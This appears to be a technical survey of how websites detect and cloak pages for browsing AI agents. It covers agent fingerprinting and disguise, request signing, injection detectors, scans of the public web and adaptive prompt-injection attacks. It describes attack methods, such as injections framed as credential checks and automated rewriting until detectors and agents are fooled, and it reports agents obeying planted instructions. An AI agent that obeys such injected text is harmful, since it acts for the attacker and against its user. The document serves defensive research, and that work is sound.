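Fingerprint randomisation varies such traits between sessions. The operator gives each browser a different screen size, time zone or set of fonts, so that a rule matching one combination no longer catches every copy. The network address and the encrypted handshake stay the same unless the operator changes those as well. The altered traits must also be consistent with each other and with everything the operator left unchanged.

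Many attempts to disguise an agent fail. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that the "stealth" modes of two agents often made them easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode replaced the browser version in the User-Agent with an older one, but a script on the page could still read the real version. Browser Use normally routed its cloud traffic through home connections, but in stealth mode 98 per cent of its visits came from addresses listed as data centres. Google's reCAPTCHA, a test for automated visitors, blocked both agents in stealth mode and admitted them without it.

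Randomness can give an agent away. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues compared six agents over 30 runs each. A normal browser sends its headers in a fixed order, but all six agents changed the order on nearly every page load. Apart from their order, the headers of Skyvern, an agent that works mainly from screenshots, looked close to those of a person's browser. In 89 per cent of Browser Use's requests, the headers described a combination of circumstances that no real browser would produce. An operator therefore does better to copy whole configurations from real machines than to vary each trait independently.

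Fayolle and colleagues also measured how much each layer of the connection reveals about the visitor. They sent six agents and several older automation tools to test websites, and made the human visits themselves from two Linux laptops. They trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each of 1,370 visits.

| What the site examines | Visits correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Network address | 60% |
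| Encrypted handshake | 45% |
| Address and handshake | 81% |
| Browser traits read by a script | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

A server can use the traits in the first three rows to choose which page to send. The browser traits mostly become available after a page has loaded and run its script, so a site that relies on them must send its poisoned content in a second step. Agents in the cloud were the easiest to identify. Agents running in a browser on the user's own machine used the user's network address and often had the same handshake as a person's Chrome.

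The 99 per cent figure would probably not hold on the open web, where people use thousands of configurations and new agents keep appearing. Kang and colleagues' classifier identified every agent, person and older crawler correctly on their own test site, but it would probably be less accurate on the open web too.

Changing the name achieves less for the plain fetchers behind chat assistants. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of the experiment because they usually retrieve pages with simple requests and run no scripts, which makes them trivial to detect. To pass as a person, such an assistant would have to fetch pages with a full browser, which costs much more per page.

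### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

An agent also reveals itself by how it fills in forms and clicks buttons. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and had 56 students do every task three times. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern.

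Every agent's pointer jumped straight to each target and clicked, whereas the students' pointers traced continuous curves. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted text into forms, while Manus typed with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes, far faster than any person. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut, a mismatch that changing the screen size would not hide.

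The researchers scored their classifier with F1, which reaches 1 only if the classifier finds every member of a class and puts nothing else in that class. It scored 0.82 using browser traits alone, partly because three of the agents had identical fingerprints on the same computer. It scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and made no errors using both.

These scores come from a closed test in which every visitor was a student or one of the seven known agents. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought it back to at least 0.93. The combined score levelled off after about a minute of observation, so a site would have to show an ordinary page first and switch later.

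A site may even be able to infer which model is driving an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same browser software while a script recorded their clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pauses. A classifier trained on these recordings identified the model with an average F1 of 0.75 on complete sessions and 0.27 after only ten events. Random guessing would have been right about 7 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on agents using different browser software did little better than chance.

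The timing of actions was the strongest clue to which model an agent was using. Adding random pauses sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal sessions, but after retraining on sessions with pauses, it recovered most of that accuracy by relying more on where and what the agents clicked. Giving every model the same browsing procedure had a similarly short-lived effect. An attacker who can recognise the model could send a poisoned page only to that model. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that an auditor using a different model would then see nothing wrong.

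Disguise still works against many of sites' current defences. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception was Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a bot that identifies itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, passed every barrier, including puzzles meant to stop bots. An attacker willing to build a classifier is harder to fool than these tools, but a disguise can still protect the agent if it leaves a cautious attacker unsure whether the visitor is an agent.

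### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets an agent prove which service it belongs to. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify the exchange, which has four steps:

1. The agent's operator generates a key pair. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can check those signatures but cannot make them.
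2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website. The address of that directory serves as the agent's identity, so the operator can replace a key without losing its reputation.
3. The agent adds three headers to each request. One gives the address at which to find the keys, another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, and the third contains the signature. The covered parts include the name of the site being visited, the times at which the signature was made and expires, and a label for the key.
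4. The site, or a delivery network acting for it, fetches the directory or uses a saved copy. It picks the key with the matching label and checks the signature. If anyone has altered a covered part, the check fails. If it succeeds, the site decides how to treat the visitor.

The site must look up the key under the directory address given in the request. If it searched all its saved keys by label alone, an impostor could sign with its own key, give another company's directory address and pass as that company.

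If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who captures the request can attach the signature to other requests to that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Signing the method and the page's path as well limits this reuse. Because the signature always covers the site's name, a hostile site cannot reuse a signature it receives to pose as the agent on another site.

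Signatures have practical advantages over published address lists. A cloud provider may rent the same address to different customers over time, and buying a dedicated block is expensive. A small developer can publish a key without owning any addresses.

### An unfinished standard with few users

The protocol is still a draft. The IETF's working group adopted the text by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google as version 00 on 1 September 2026, and the draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The work is behind schedule, since the group had planned to send a finished specification to the IETF's steering group in April 2026.

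Some companies already sign their agents' requests. ChatGPT Agent sent signature headers in Fayolle and colleagues' tests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change and found signatures on only a few of the requests. Wang and colleagues name Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that do not sign their requests. Several bot-detection services can check signatures, but until most legitimate agents sign, a site cannot treat a missing signature as evidence of bad intent.

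The best evidence that proving identity would reduce refusals comes from an older method, the published address list. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's own fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. Both used the name Claude-User, but only the real fetcher's requests came from Anthropic's listed addresses. The real fetcher retrieved 77 per cent of the pages. It skipped another 14 per cent because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2 per cent.

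The real fetcher also ran on different software, so the address may not explain the whole improvement, and the test covered only one company. Still, most of these sites were evidently rejecting requests that falsely used Claude's name, rather than Claude itself. A signature should let developers who own no address range prove their identity, although nobody has yet repeated the comparison with signed requests.

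### What a signature gives a hostile site

A valid signature on a request proves who sent it, but doesn't verify the page that comes back. The site's operator can check the signature, confirm that the visitor is a particular company's agent and then serve it false content. Proving that a publisher wrote a page requires the publisher to sign the content.

Signing also lets a hostile site identify agents reliably. If a request carries a valid signature from a known agent, the site can serve the poisoned page with almost no risk of showing it to a person by mistake. The server can check the signature before it sends any of the page, so the attacker doesn't need a script, training data or a minute of observation to detect the agent.

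Companies are now also working on identifying the user behind the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that when millions of people use the same agent, a site can identify the service but not the person it acts for, so it may have to block everyone if one of them commits fraud. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes one solution, a hashed user ID, which is a scrambled identifier that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. If the identifier stays the same between visits, a hostile site could also use it to target one user with a deceptive page that other users of the same agent would never see.

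An agent that signs every request gains access to honest sites but also becomes easier for dishonest sites to target. It then has to rely on other defences, such as a reference fetch or strict limits on what it can do after reading a page.

### Why sites want to know

Site owners have good reasons to object to agents that hide. Fayolle and colleagues report that AI traffic raises hosting bills, reduces advertising revenue when no person sees the page, and takes away owners' control over whether companies train models on their content. Heavy crawling can also slow a site for its human visitors. More than 57 per cent of web requests now come from machines, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, so sites cannot treat the cost of serving them as marginal.

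Some site owners want AI clients to pay for access. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 3.9 per cent of the refusals of AI clients used error code 402, which means that the crawler must pay. Owners cannot request this payment from a client they take for a person. They may also want to distinguish between uses, for instance by admitting an agent that is buying a train ticket and refusing a crawler that collects training data.

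Other sites use decoy pages against bots. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends visitors it has identified as bots to AI-generated pages designed to waste their time and computing power. This is also agent-targeted cloaking, but the site uses it to defend itself. An undeclared agent working for one person can look exactly like a scraper that ignores the rules, so it may be sent to these pages and report what it reads there. A disguise that lowers the risk of one kind of false page can therefore raise the risk of decoys if it fails.

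Proof of an agent's identity does not settle whether a site should admit it, as Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity*. Amazon, for example, deliberately blocks Meta's Muse from its shop. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, contrasts this with Walmart, which partners with the agent companies but accidentally blocked agents with its checks for human visitors. Signatures could prevent such accidental blocks, but they would only make Amazon's deliberate block more reliable.

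### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

The conflict over undeclared fetching became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of evading sites' rules. Cloudflare said Perplexity switched to a User-Agent imitating Chrome when sites blocked its declared crawler. As a test, Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers in robots.txt, and Perplexity could still answer questions about their content. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

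Perplexity rejected the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside company that runs browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page when a user asks about it acts on that user's behalf, and that this differs from crawling the web to build a collection.

The two companies disagreed about who had sent the requests and which rules applied to them. Web Bot Auth would help only a little with the first question, since it can confirm that Perplexity sent a signed request but can't rule out that it sent an unsigned one. AI companies also disagree about the rules, in particular whether robots.txt applies to a fetch that a user has started. Chen and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the sites that exclude such fetchers in robots.txt serve them anyway.

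Their survey also found that 20.3 per cent of sites refused clients calling themselves Perplexity-User, which might tempt a company to hide its agent's identity. But if many agents pose as browsers, site owners will trust browsers less and put more obstacles in front of people. Chen and colleagues caution against reading their results as advice to impersonate Chrome.

### Declared fetches with undeclared audits

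An operator can combine the two strategies. The agent makes its main request under its own name, signed if possible, and the operator occasionally adds a reference fetch. Honest sites can then recognise nearly all of the agent's traffic, while a site that cloaks pages risks being caught.

Suppose the operator audits 5 per cent of fetches at random, and a site serves altered pages to every declared agent. If every audit detects the alteration, the chance of catching the site is 64 per cent after 20 visits and 95 per cent after 60. A company with millions of users quickly makes that many visits to a popular site, and the audits add only one request for every twenty fetches. A developer with a handful of users would learn very little at the same audit rate.

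These random audits would miss an attack aimed at a single visit 95 per cent of the time, and the audits don't help users who read an altered page before an audit catches it. Random audits are therefore enough only for routine reading, and every dangerous step still needs a live check.

The audit must pass as a person's visit, so it has the same weaknesses as other disguises, but on a smaller scale. An audit is easier to hide than a working agent because it only has to load a page, without typing or clicking, which gives the site much less behaviour to analyse. It can also use a full, unmodified browser on an ordinary home connection, which would be expensive for every fetch. The agent's own copy of the page still comes from the real, signed fetcher, so the comparison covers pages that a site reserves for verified agents.

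Site owners could reasonably complain that the audits are the kind of undeclared traffic they object to. An operator can meet much of that objection by auditing at a low rate, checking only pages that the site has already served to the declared agent, and using the second copy only for comparison. It should also disclose the audits publicly. If a site refuses the declared agent, the operator should accept the refusal and tell the user, because fetching the page while identifying as Chrome would use the audit to bypass the site's decision.

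Chen and colleagues set similar limits in their study and never logged in, solved a challenge or bypassed an access control. An audit that follows those rules will sometimes fail to get the version of a page that a browser would receive. The operator should then record the page as unchecked, because an incomplete comparison isn't evidence that the agent received what a person would see.

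## Screening pages for planted instructions

An agent's operator often has only one copy of a page, because nobody made a reference fetch or the site refused it. The operator can still inspect that copy before the model reads it. Screening software searches the page for planted instructions, then removes them, blocks the page or warns the model. A full pipeline has five steps:

1. Open the page in a browser engine, which runs the scripts and applies the styling, so that the software can work out what would appear on a screen.
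2. Remove text that a person could not see.
3. Convert the rest to a page view, the form in which the model gets the page.
4. Run a detector, a program that scores the page for injected instructions.
5. Mark whatever remains as untrusted and pass it to the model.

Many agents run only some of these steps. For example, a fetcher that doesn't apply a page's styling cannot tell hidden text from visible text.

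### What each page view keeps

To see what each view drops, suppose a small museum's page gives its opening hours and a ticket price of £8 next to a crossed-out £10. It also has a map, a poster saved as a picture, and refund terms that unfold when a visitor clicks. The code also contains a programmer's comment and the label "Old price", which is shrunk to one pixel and meant for screen-reader users. Neither appears on the screen. Typical converters would treat these harmless items as follows.

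| Item | HTML | Plain text | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "Old price" label | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Folded refund terms | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Written description of the map | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Programmer's comment | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
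| Words inside the poster | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, confirmed part of this pattern with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions. Text extraction dropped the two in a code comment and an image description, but passed on the other four, including white text on a white background and a block that browsers don't display. Saxton's agents reported all four as untrusted and obeyed none of them.

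Deleting everything a person can't see would have removed three of those four, but it would damage the museum's page. Plain text doesn't preserve the line through the £10, so without the hidden label the model gets two prices and no sign of which one applies. It would delete the refund terms too, although any visitor can open them. Agents that work from the accessibility tree also need hidden labels to operate a site, because the word "Search" may appear only in the hidden label of a button that shows a magnifying glass.

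It is also hard to define what a person can see. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested for ten hiding techniques, such as tiny text, text behind another element and text whose contrast with its background is below 4.5 to 1. That contrast threshold comes from accessibility guidelines, and a filter that used it would also delete plenty of legible grey small print.

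An operator could instead keep the hidden text and tell the model that it is hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found some support for this. They had 13 models summarise 100 pages containing real injections, with each page in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs on plain text, but in only 1.1 per cent on either HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The smallest models reached 8 per cent on plain text. The researchers attribute the gap to the markup, which shows that an instruction sits in a comment or an invisible block. But HTML is much longer, and a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page exceeded the model's input limit.

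A cloaked page can put its instruction in visible text, because people never receive that page. Zychlinski's demand for a private key, for example, looked like an ordinary login step. A filter that removes hidden text would leave such a demand in place, and the detector could rely only on its wording.

### What scans of the public web found

Google (2026) searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl's web archive, whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and people reviewed the results. Most raw matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The real injections were mainly pranks, business promotion, guidance on how to summarise a page and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google considered them crude.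 Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase may have started from a very small base.

Khodayari and colleagues searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection, then reviewed the matches, grouping near-identical ones. Only 43 per cent of the matches were real injections, a total of 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by network address, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in places that browsers never display, such as response headers, code comments and metadata.

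Few of the injections threatened an agent's user. The most common was an instruction to return random numbers, which would spoil the data of anyone scraping the site. Others claimed copyright, protected personal information or tested whether a visitor was a bot. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security firm Forcepoint, who took shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues saw the practice becoming routine but found no evidence of coordination.

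In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined only the headers that servers send with a page, using 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, but nearly all of them only pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

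Such text reaches a model only if the fetching tool passes on the part of the response that contains it. In Andrews's tests, Claude models running in Claude Code found the planted headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, and ignored them by default. When the user told the models to follow the site's directions, they obeyed the headers in seven of nine runs.

Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. These sites already distinguish AI bots from other visitors, which agent-targeted cloaking requires, but the header doesn't show that they alter their pages.

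All three scans relied largely or entirely on pages from Common Crawl, whose crawler identifies itself to the sites it visits. A site can send that crawler an ordinary page and send ChatGPT or Claude a poisoned one, a gap that Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge. Time magazine's site, for instance, refused requests labelled as Common Crawl, so its ads aimed at AI agents would probably never have entered the archive.

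Revisiting a page as a different kind of client may not show whether the site is cloaking either. Khodayari and colleagues used an automated browser to open pages with injections in their HTML elements three months later, and about a third of the injections had disappeared. The owners might have edited those pages, or the sites might have shown the automated browser different content.

### A detector trained on injections that agents met

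Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, started *BrowseSafe++* from pages that a browser agent had read in everyday use. If a site cloaked a page for that agent, their collection could include the poisoned version. They didn't keep copies of what the sites served to ordinary browsers, so nobody can tell which pages were cloaked.

Between September 2025 and September 2026, an AI classifier and a set of phrase rules picked out 1.15 million candidate pages. The researchers removed duplicates, then had three large models each vote twice on whether a page contained a working injection. They kept a page if at least four of the six votes were yes, and only 5.3 per cent of pages passed. They then replaced the private details around each injection with invented ones and left the injection itself unchanged. After further checks, they had 32,187 pages with injections from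 live websites, and they added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark.

Each poisoned page has a twin without the injection. This matters because a detector that trains on unrelated good and bad pages may learn to recognise their topics or layouts instead of the attack. The training therefore penalises the detector for misclassifying either page, and adds a term that compares the two:

softplus(0.5 − score of poisoned page + score of clean page), where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

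The term shrinks as the poisoned page's score rises above its twin's. The resulting detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, have only 0.8 billion parameters each. The text detector scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the whole page, so an injection counts equally wherever it appears.

| Page view | Poisoned pages caught (recall) | Clean pages flagged | Time per page |
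|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98% | 1.35% | 213 ms |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.40% | 81 ms |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.77% | 144 ms |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.08% | 181 ms |

The recall figures can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates because half of the test pages were poisoned. Screening a thousand text pages costs about 18 US cents. Using a frontier model as the detector costs between $19 and $181 and gives worse results. GPT-6 Astra, the best of those models overall, flagged 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 per cent but missed more attacks.

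A stricter threshold cuts the small text detector's false alarms on Markdown pages to 0.88 per cent, but it also lowers recall to about 84 per cent.

Three features of the benchmark may make detection look easier than it is. It includes only pages that a classifier or phrase rule flagged and that most of the models' votes confirmed, so it contains no injections that such tools miss. The researchers also kept only pages on which the injection appeared in all four views, which excludes attacks that a conversion would hide from the detector. Finally, an AI model rewrote the text around each injection but not the injection itself. A detector trained on these pairs could learn to spot the injection by its different style, a clue that would be missing on a live page.

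Models can also obey injections they can recognise. Fifteen models carried out tasks on the poisoned pages and, in a separate test, judged whether the same pages contained an attack. In 74 per cent of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the other test. Asking the model doing the task to watch for attacks is therefore a poor substitute for a separate detector that can block the page.

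### Existing detectors on attacks built to work

In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing detectors on more capable attacks. MUZZLE is an automated attacker that monitors a browsing agent, picks a spot on a page that the agent is likely to read, and rewrites its injection until it hijacks the agent. Many of its injections presented the harmful action as a verification step that the user's task required. The researchers inserted 79 successful injections into recorded page contents to make 817 poisoned samples, and added 109 clean ones. The table shows five of the nine detectors.

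| Detector | Poisoned pages flagged | Injection text alone flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard, first version | 22.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's detector, version 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's detector, version 2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |

The developers of all nine detectors had reported near-perfect results in their own tests. Llama Guard 4 flagged most injections when they were presented alone but few inside a page, so the surrounding text evidently masks the attack. DataSentinel did the reverse, which surprised the researchers. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught nine attacks in ten, but only because it flagged almost everything.

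Zero false alarms on 109 clean samples is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The low detection rates are more informative, because MUZZLE optimised its injections to fool agents and did not try to evade detectors.

### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues' count suggests that roughly one page in 100,000 is poisoned. Suppose a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate screens 10 million pages. About 100 of them are poisoned, and the detector catches 90. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,999,900 clean pages, or about 100,000. That is roughly 1,100 false alarms for every poisoned page it catches.

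Better recall barely helps, because a detector that caught every attack but had the same false-alarm rate would still raise 1,000 false alarms per attack. To reduce that to one false alarm per attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, far below any rate in the tests above.

Perplexity's data show this effect. The classifier on its agent flagged about 603,000 pages in a little over a year. The later vote confirmed 58,036 injections, including some that the phrase rules had flagged instead, so at most about one in ten of the classifier's flags were correct.

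False alarms affect ordinary users. If an agent reads twenty harmless pages to answer a question, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that alarms are independent. At the 7.4 per cent rate measured on Markdown, the chance is 79 per cent. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues put their detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and blocked every flagged page, the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9 to 91.2 per cent.

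The figure of one in 100,000 describes an archive of public pages, and agents don't visit pages at random. Several differences would raise the rate at which agents encounter planted instructions. Agents open emails, shared documents and other pages behind a login, which Common Crawl doesn't collect, and more than a fifth of the BrowseSafe++ pages are of these kinds. The archive also misses cloaked pages, and a phrase search misses unusual wording. Attackers also have good reason to put their pages where agents will look, such as high in the search results for a common question.

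Other differences would lower the rate. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the most popular sites, which agents probably visit often, and many of the injections they counted were harmless to an agent's user. Perplexity could calculate the rate for its own agent, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read in total.

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how common poisoned pages are. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would raise about 11 false alarms for every attack it caught if one page in 1,000 were poisoned, and about one if one page in 100 were. The same detector could therefore be useful on strangers' emails but useless on encyclopaedia articles.

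False alarms also do less harm if the software deletes only the suspicious passage and keeps the rest of the page. *MINE* (2026) describes such a filter, which needs no training. Its developers tested it against injections written with full knowledge of how it works. A model using the filter still answered 85 per cent of questions correctly and followed the injection in 5 per cent of cases. On a harder set with longer texts, those figures were 65 and 23 per cent.

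### Marking text as untrusted

Text that passes the detector still reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. Operators can try to keep the two apart with Spotlighting, which uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from the page's text and instructs the model to treat them differently. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the page, so that the page's text isn't the last thing the model reads. Both methods add only a few tokens, work with any model and leave the page's content intact.

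Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested both defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. The attacks that come with AgentDojo succeeded as rarely as 1 per cent of the time. When a search program revised the attacks to suit each defence, they succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

One attack text that defeated Prompt Sandwiching stated that company policy required a credential check before the user's request could be fulfilled, and listed the attacker's commands as the steps of that check. Reminding the model of the user's request does not help against this attack, because the text makes the commands look necessary for fulfilling that request. The pages that demanded a key from Cursor and a name from Claude used the same pretext.

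### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions, by giving it examples in which a document contains an instruction and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. Many commercial models learn to give the developer's rules the highest priority, followed by the user's request and then fetched content. This training requires no extra processing per page and, unlike a detector, doesn't block harmless pages.

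Training has made simple attacks much less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attack texts had largely stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks that people devised for a public competition, the Gray Swan Arena, succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. An attacker who copies the injections in BrowseSafe++ unchanged succeeds on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks.

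These results show how models respond to texts that already exist. An attacker can write a new one, test it and revise it.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and devotes substantial resources to breaking it. They tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They included marking methods, detectors and specially trained models. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences.

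Three of the four methods Nasr and colleagues used relied on software to propose an attack, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and none proved robust. The attackers had large computing budgets because the aim was to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Each defence was also tested alone, so the results don't show how several would perform together.

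Later tests also measured the attacker's effort. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts per task, starting from an injection found on a real page. After each failure, one model analysed why the injection had not worked and another rewrote it. The success rate rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 per cent against five other models.

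False answers were much easier to obtain than harmful actions. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded on 41 per cent of tasks that required only a changed answer and 8 per cent of tasks that required the agent to alter something, such as a file or a message.

The small detector slowed this attacker down. It blocked 95 per cent of the original injections when placed in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the attacker learned to get past it.

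| Attack success on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 4% | 1% |
| Within 8 attempts | 79% | 60% |
| Within 64 attempts | 94% | 84% |

The agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that altered something despite the detector, so the result would not have warned the user.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a stronger attacker made up of teams of AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. In 100 simulated tasks, it tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Every model's resistance dropped significantly as the attacker became more capable, and even the most robust models fell for some attacks from its strongest versions. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 resisted very little, despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers warn that future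 models might remain vulnerable, because attackers will improve along with them.

The test may overstate the danger, because most of the tool calls were harmless in themselves. A model that would log a stranger's blood pressure on command might still refuse to send out a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless calls to measure whether models ignore injected instructions in general, not only those that look dangerous. They also switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models.

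A website operator sees less than these attackers did, because the site receives only the agent's further requests, not its answer or the state of the user's files. But an attacker can subscribe to the same agent and test instructions privately, where 64 attempts cost little. The attacker can then use a cloaking site to continue testing on visiting agents, sending each one a slightly different text and recording which versions lead it to open a particular link, without any person seeing the failed versions.

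Some checks are harder for an attacker to manipulate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, under more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to inspect each reply before it left the system, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this when it has a list of the strings to look for, but it has no comparable list of the false claims that a page might put into an answer.

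*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes from this line of work that a detector scoring 10 per cent better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It adds that defences that withstand such attackers tend to use something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

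## What signed pages and public logs can prove

An attacker can reword an instruction until a detector misses it, but can't forge another organisation's digital signature. Provenance, which usually rests on such signatures, is checkable evidence of who published a piece of content and whether anyone has changed it. An agent's operator might want evidence on four separate questions about a page:

- Which server sent it?
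- Who published it?
- Has anyone altered it?
- Does everyone get the same version?

Cloaking depends on the answer to the last question, and a signature alone can't supply it.

The techniques below all use cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Changing a single letter in a file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code.

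### TLS identifies the server

TLS encrypts connections to addresses that begin with https. The server presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to confirm that the holder of a particular key controls the domain name. The server proves that it holds the key by signing part of the opening handshake. The agent and the server agree on secret keys, encrypt everything they exchange and attach a check code to each piece, so that either side notices if someone changes the data on the way.

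HTTPS lets an agent check which domain it has reached and that nobody altered the page in transit. It doesn't show who wrote the page, which may contain a stranger's comment or an advertiser's text. The current version of TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS, is 1.3. HTTPS accounts for 95 to 99 per cent of navigation in Chrome, according to ITdaily's *Chrome to Default to HTTPS in 2026*. Google planned to have Chrome warn about unencrypted public sites by default from October 2026, according to heise online's *Chrome to warn about HTTP connections by default from 2026*.

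A cloaking site can have a valid certificate, in which case TLS protects its poisoned page in transit to the agent. TLS also gives the agent no evidence of the page's contents that it could show anyone else. According to TLSNotary, a project that tries to fill this gap, the client holds the key used to compute the check codes, so it could alter the page after the session and compute a matching code. A user who complains about a cloaked page can therefore offer only a copy that they might have edited.

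### Signed HTTP Exchanges

A Signed HTTP Exchange attaches the signature to the page instead of the connection. The site signs a request together with its response, and any server can then store and deliver the signed file. The browser checks the signature and shows the original site's address, as web.dev's *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)* describes. Google Search uses the format to load results before the user clicks on them, without revealing the user to the site. A valid exchange shows which domain published the page and that nobody has altered it since.

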